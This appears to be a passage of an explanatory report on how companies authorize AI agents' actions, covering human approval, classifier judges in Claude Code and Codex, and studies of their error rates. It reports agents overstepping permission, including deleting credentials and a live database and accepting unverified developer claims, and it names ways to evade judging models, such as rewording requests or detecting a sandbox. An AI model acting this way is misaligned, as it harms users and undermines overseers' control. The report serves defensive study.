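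NIST also describes a risk when agents can ask people for more than a yes or no. Under the Model Context Protocol, an agent can ask for information during a task, and it might ask for a password. Someone used to answering the agent's questions might provide one, and the agent could then act as that person. The protocol warns against using this feature for sensitive information.

People can be asked less often if they approve a plan in advance, which NIST calls a "flight plan". Before the agent opens any email, Nia could approve three payments totalling €6,650, each to the account on file. The enforcement point would allow those payments without asking again and block anything else. Progent similarly requests approval only for policy updates that widen the agent's permissions, which were only 6% of updates in its tests.

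A rough calculation can help a company decide when to ask. Let *p* be the chance that a request is unauthorized, *d* the chance that the approver notices, *L* the loss that a refusal would prevent, and *c* the cost of asking, including the delay. Asking is worth it when

p × d × L > c

Suppose a careful review costs €10 and catches nine in ten unauthorized payments. The other figures are also invented.

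| Payment of €4,800 | Chance it is unauthorized | Average loss prevented per review | Worth €10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| To a new account | 1 in 50 | €86.40 | Yes |
| To the account on file, for an approved invoice | 1 in 10,000 | €0.43 | No |

The calculation also supports asking before rare but disastrous actions, such as deleting a live database. If an unauthorized deletion could cost the company €1 million, the €10 review would be justified even at a 1 in 10,000 chance that the deletion was unauthorized, because the review would prevent an average loss of €90.

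Consent fatigue lowers *d*. Suppose the company asked the finance manager to approve every routine payment, and the manager became so used to approving them that they noticed only one in ten bad requests. Reviewing a new account would then prevent an average loss of €9.60. The review would no longer be worth its cost, even for the payments most likely to be fraudulent.

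## Can the model judge for itself what it is permitted to do?

The invoice rule works because the company's records contain every fact that makes a payment acceptable. Other requests are vaguer. Suppose Nia asks an agent to tidy up her inbox, which contains newsletters, old meeting reminders and a signed supplier contract from 2023. She has clearly allowed some changes, but the agent's token may have only the scope "mail:write", which covers deleting the contract as well as the newsletters.

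The company could add narrower rules, but each would keep or delete the wrong messages. A ban on deletion would keep the contract but also every newsletter. A rule allowing the agent to delete anything over two years old would remove the contract along with the reminders. Protecting all messages with attachments would save the contract but also many advertising brochures. A human assistant could manage without these rules by understanding that Nia wants to find things more easily and that losing a contract would defeat that purpose.

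A language model can also compare an action with the purpose of a request, which an ordinary access rule can't. This makes the model an appealing choice for deciding what Nia has permitted.

### How well agents infer their limits

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user called Emily who asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent returns a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted some promotions. Emily loses nothing important, but the agent still exceeded its permission because she had asked only for suggestions.

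The researchers collected 44 documented cases of agents overstepping and expanded them into 286 tasks. For each task, they listed actions that the agent was technically able to take but the user had not authorized. They ran four models in three agent programs, at low and high reasoning effort. Agents took at least one of the listed actions in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. The true rate in these tasks could be higher, because the count leaves out any unauthorized action that wasn't on the list. But the tasks came from known failures, so the figure is weak evidence of how often agents overstep in everyday work.

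Agents overstepped at almost the same rate with low reasoning effort (19.3%) as with high effort (19.1%). They also overstepped about as often when the unauthorized action was harmful as when it was harmless, which suggests that teaching a model to avoid harm doesn't reliably teach it to stay within its permission. In matched tasks, ordinary pressures led to more overstepping (23.5%) than planted malicious instructions did (17.6%), so a company that defends only against attackers would miss much of the problem.

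Agents are more likely to stay within their limits when someone writes those limits down. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents pairs of requests that differed only in whether they stated what the user had authorized. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, never overstepped when the request included this statement, but overstepped in 17.1% of the same scenarios without it. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to clean up a folder that contains two junk files and the only copy of a live system's credentials. Three of the four agent products deleted the credentials.

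The rate also depended on the program running the model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% across agent programs. Rates were lowest in OpenHands, which asks the user before continuing. *SNARE* (2026), a related test, found overstepping in 19.51% of harmless coding requests. That is very close to the figure from Zhang and colleagues, but probably by coincidence, since the tests used different tasks and both were designed to find situations where agents are likely to overstep.

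Asking the user may help. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs when they consulted the user before finishing, and in 21.6% when they did not. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for model, agent program, reasoning effort and kind of task. But agents chose when to ask, so asking may not have caused all of the difference. The simulated user also answered every question and refused every unauthorized proposal, which a busy person would not do.

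### Authority claimed in conversation

When an agent asks for permission, the answer usually reaches the model as text. The words "the finance manager has approved the new account" are the same whether the finance manager, a fraudster or another agent wrote them. The model can judge whether the message is plausible, but it can't tell from the text who sent it.

*Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (Abbas and Xu, 2026) tested what happens when a model tries to check such a claim by itself. A user told each of five models, without evidence, that they had helped develop it, then asked it to devise a test that would distinguish a developer from an ordinary user. If the model agreed, the user gave it detailed technical answers prepared in advance, partly from public documentation, and asked for a verdict.

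| Model | Claim alone | Response to the request for a test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Rejected | Refused to set one | Cannot verify |
| ChatGPT | Rejected | Set one, as a test of knowledge only | Cannot verify |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | Rejected | Set one | Verified |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Rejected | Set one | Verified |
| Llama 3.2 | Rejected | Set one | Accepted the user as its developer |

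Three of the models therefore accepted an identity that they had initially said they couldn't confirm. The researchers report one outcome per model and no repeated trials, so this isn't a 60% failure rate, but it does show how the mistake can happen. Good answers are evidence that someone knows the subject, but the models had no staff records or secret answers to check them against, whereas a bank that asks a caller security questions at least has the correct answers on file.

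Abbas and Xu distinguish false authentication from actually giving the user more access. According to Qwen's and Mistral's output, their verdict gave the user no new access, and Llama continued to refuse requests for keys and other secrets. A model's description of its own access is weak evidence, and the researchers did not observe any tool use. The experiment therefore doesn't show what an agent connected to a payment service would do after accepting a false identity.

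The model's verdict becomes dangerous if other software relies on it. Suppose the invoice agent questions someone who claims to be the finance manager, is satisfied with the answers, and saves "finance manager, verified" in its notes. The next day, the agent might treat that note as fact and accept a new bank account from the same person. Abbas and Xu recommend that any record of a person's role include who confirmed it, and that no text written by a user or model be able to create or change that confirmation.

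A similar problem arises between agents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that when a main agent gives work to a sub-agent, the instructions appear where a user's message would normally be, so every task looks to the sub-agent as if the user had authorized it. Claude Code checks the task before handing it over, while it can still compare the instructions with what the user asked for.

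### Belief, intention and permission

In *SoK*, a survey of research on agent security, Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) divide an agent's work into three stages. *Belief* is what the agent takes to be true, based on what it has read. *Intention* is the plan it forms from those beliefs. *Permission* is what the system lets it do. The researchers argue that many failures occur because an agent's permissions stay the same while its beliefs and plans become less trustworthy.

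For the €4,800 payment, the agent believed the supplier had a new account, intended to pay invoice 311 into it, and was configured with permission to submit payments of up to €5,000. The company could have intervened at any stage by marking the email as untrusted, comparing the agent's plan with Nia's request, or checking the account before the payment.

The confused deputy account explains the same payment in terms of whose authority the agent was using and for whom. It is less useful for explaining failures in which nobody misled the agent. Shi and colleagues describe a phone agent that reportedly got its users' accounts frozen in December 2025 by tapping the screen faster than a human could to buy tickets. The users had asked for the tickets, so no outsider was using their authority. In the three-stage account, the fault was in the plan. Similarly, the agent that wiped PocketOS's database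 said it had believed the deletion would affect only a test system.

The three-stage account thus covers more kinds of failure, but it is less precise about permission. Shi and colleagues propose allowing an action only if

(trust in the beliefs × trust in the plan) ÷ risk of the action ≥ a safety threshold

The risk is the highest of three scores: how confidential the data is, how hard the action is to undo, and how widely its effects could spread. A result just below the threshold would trigger a request for human confirmation, and a much lower one would block the action.

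None of these terms represents who is entitled to decide. Suppose the agent finds excellent evidence that the supplier has changed banks. Its belief and plan would then receive high trust scores, but the finance manager still wouldn't have accepted the account. A system that relied on the formula could allow a payment that nobody had authorized.

The scores are also the researchers' own estimates, not measurements, and the thresholds in the worked examples seem impossible to meet. In one example, hidden text in an advertisement tells an agent to transfer money. The trust scores are 0.09 and 0.3 and the risk is 1.0, which gives 0.027, far below the threshold of 1.5. But if trust scores cannot exceed 1, as the examples imply, even a transfer that the user had clearly requested could score at most 1.0. The phone agent has a threshold of 1.2, but with a risk of 0.9, complete trust would give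 only about 1.11.

Shi and colleagues also try to prove that fixed permissions can't govern agents. They suppose that a checker could predict whether any agent would ever break its permissions. They then imagine an agent that runs some other program and deletes protected files only if that program finishes. The checker's prediction would reveal whether the program finishes, but no general method can determine this for every program, a result known as the halting problem.

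The proof shows that nobody can build a perfect predictor for every possible agent, but it doesn't rule out using fixed rules to stop an agent, because an enforcement point only has to recognise a forbidden deletion when the agent requests it. The three-stage account is therefore more useful for finding where an agent went wrong than for deciding what it was permitted to do. Shi and colleagues present it mainly as a way to organise existing research.

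### Using a second model as the judge

An agent trying to finish a task has a reason to interpret its permissions broadly. Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore given a separate model the narrower job of approving or blocking the agent's actions.

In Claude Code's auto mode, as Anthropic first described it, a classifier model decides whether to allow or block each action, except for actions that only read or search and edits to files inside the current project. Those edits are exempt because developers can usually review and reverse them. The classifier first makes a quick, deliberately cautious decision. If that decision is "block", it reconsiders the action with more reasoning.

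The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. The agent therefore can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and hostile text in a document can't reach it directly. But the classifier also lacks context. If the agent proposes cancelling a job the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's identifier or made it up.

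Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees' agents and 52 real actions that had gone beyond what a user wanted. The classifier blocked 0.4% of the ordinary actions and missed 17% of the 52 that had gone too far. With only 52 cases, chance alone means the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, an agent asked to clean up a proposed code change might overwrite the project's history. The request is evidence that the user permitted some changes, but not that they permitted overwriting the history. Adjusting the classifier's instructions didn't solve this without causing worse problems elsewhere.

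The classifier did much worse on requests that were deliberately ambiguous about the target, the extent of the change or the risk. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 128 such requests. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the unauthorized actions, partly because agents made some changes by editing project files, which the classifier did not check. Among the actions it did check, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unauthorized ones and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones. These requests were much harder than ordinary work, but they are also the cases where fixed rules help least.

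In OpenAI's coding agent Codex, a separate model reviews an action only when it falls outside the agent's *sandbox*, a restricted area in which the agent can work freely. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with 10,000 actions. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them, and the reviewing model approved 713 of the other 720. After four of the seven refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

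The reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial cases of overeager behaviour and approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. The second figure is a weaker measure of accuracy than it seems, because users sometimes approve requests they shouldn't.

### Whether people do better

People may be poor judges too, especially when an agent keeps asking them for permission. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which a research company had 1,053 paid testers work with a coding agent and replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

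Using both would have helped very little. The classifier missed 116 of the commands, and the testers caught only six of those.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, and the testers were not protecting their own work. The test also measured whether people noticed danger, which is easier to judge than whether an ambiguous request covers an action. The result still makes approving every step seem like a poor alternative. Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of plans, which suggests that people pay more attention to a whole plan.

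Anthropic has since made the classifier the default. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan start in auto mode from release 2.1.283. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

| Judge | Test | Unauthorized or dangerous actions missed | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's classifier | Real actions inside Anthropic | 17% | 0.4% |
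| Claude Code's classifier | Ambiguous requests from Ji and colleagues | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Claude Code's classifier | Clearly dangerous commands | 11% | Not tested |
| Human testers | The same dangerous commands | 86.4% | Not tested |
| Codex's reviewer | Artificial overeager actions and user-approved requests | 9.7% | 0.9% |

### Showing the judge what an action does

Some mistakes happen because the judging model can't see an action's effects. A command to clear out temporary files may run instructions stored in the project, so it might delete only those files in one project but the source code in another. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a system called Caper that runs each command in a sandbox first. Caper then gives the model a short report of what changed and what the command tried to send over the network. If the model blocks the command, Caper restores the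 earlier state.

The researchers wrote 102 tasks in which a normal-looking command did hidden damage, and paired each with a task in which the same command was harmless. A model that saw only the conversation and the command blocked the harmless version in 61.8% of pairs. When the model also saw the report of effects, this rate fell to 1.0%, and the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm fell from 17.6% to 7.8%. Asking the model to predict the effects reduced the share that ended in harm further, to 3.9%, but the model still blocked 61.8% of the harmless commands.

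Caper can't undo an email or a payment, so it has to run the commands with the network disconnected. For a payment, the company could instead give the judging model the account number and the information about it in the supplier's record. The tests also didn't include attackers who adapt to Caper, for example by writing a program that does nothing harmful when it detects a sandbox.

### Ten thousand actions

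A low error rate can still produce many errors when agents take many actions. Suppose a company's agents attempt 10,000 actions, 50 of them unauthorized, and the model judging them allows 10% of the unauthorized actions and blocks 1% of the permitted ones.

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Permitted | About 100 | About 9,850 | 9,950 |

The model blocks about 145 actions, but only 45 of them (31%) are unauthorized. A reviewer who sees so many false alarms might start approving blocked actions without much thought. Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.4% would leave about 40 false alarms, so just over half of the blocked actions would be unauthorized.

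The model reduces the share of unauthorized actions among those allowed from one in 200 to about one in 2,000. Whether that is good enough depends on what the five missed actions are. Five wrongly archived newsletters would hardly matter, but five payments of €4,800 would cost the company €24,000. An attacker could also keep rewording a request until the model missed it, so the 10% miss rate might not hold under attack.

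If all the requests were as ambiguous as those Ji and colleagues used, the model would miss about 35 unauthorized actions and block more than 3,000 permitted ones. Companies therefore need to measure the model's errors on their own requests, including the vaguest ones.

### Combining rules and judgement

One view is that only rules enforced outside the model count as authorization, because an email can't influence them and an auditor can read them. A judging model only estimates what the user has permitted, and it can be wrong. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that their reviewer "sacrifices determinism for expressivity" compared with traditional security, and that it does not guarantee security.

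The opposing view is that some judgement is unavoidable, because people give permission in ordinary language, which leaves gaps. Even a fixed rule for Nia's inbox would depend on someone's interpretation of "tidy up". If rules interrupt people too often, people may also broaden them until they protect very little. Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules allowing some commands without a prompt. Most of those rules allowed any command or were broad enough to have nearly the same effect.

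The first view is right that a model can't create permission by deciding that an action seems reasonable. But a model can help to work out what permission someone has already given, as a new employee does when following a vague instruction. The safest way to combine the two is to require both:

allow an action only if the fixed rules allow it **and** the judging model finds that the request covers it

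The rules then block any action they forbid, even if the model mistakenly approves it. Suppose 30 of the 50 unauthorized actions are payments to accounts that aren't on file. A fixed rule would block all 30, leaving the model to judge the other 20. At a 10% miss rate, it would miss two instead of five.

Current products only partly follow this design. OpenAI's reviewer can approve a single action outside the sandbox's standing limits but can't widen the limits themselves, so the documentation calls it "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". Claude Code has "hard denies", which are categories of action, such as sending secrets to outsiders, that its classifier is designed never to approve. But the classifier has to recognise that an action falls into one of these categories, so a hard deny is less certain than a comparison of account numbers.

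For Nia's inbox, the company could let the model decide which messages to archive, because she can easily restore them. The agent could show her a list before deleting anything, and a fixed rule could prevent it from permanently deleting messages or forwarding them outside the company. If the model mistook the contract for clutter, Nia could still get it back.
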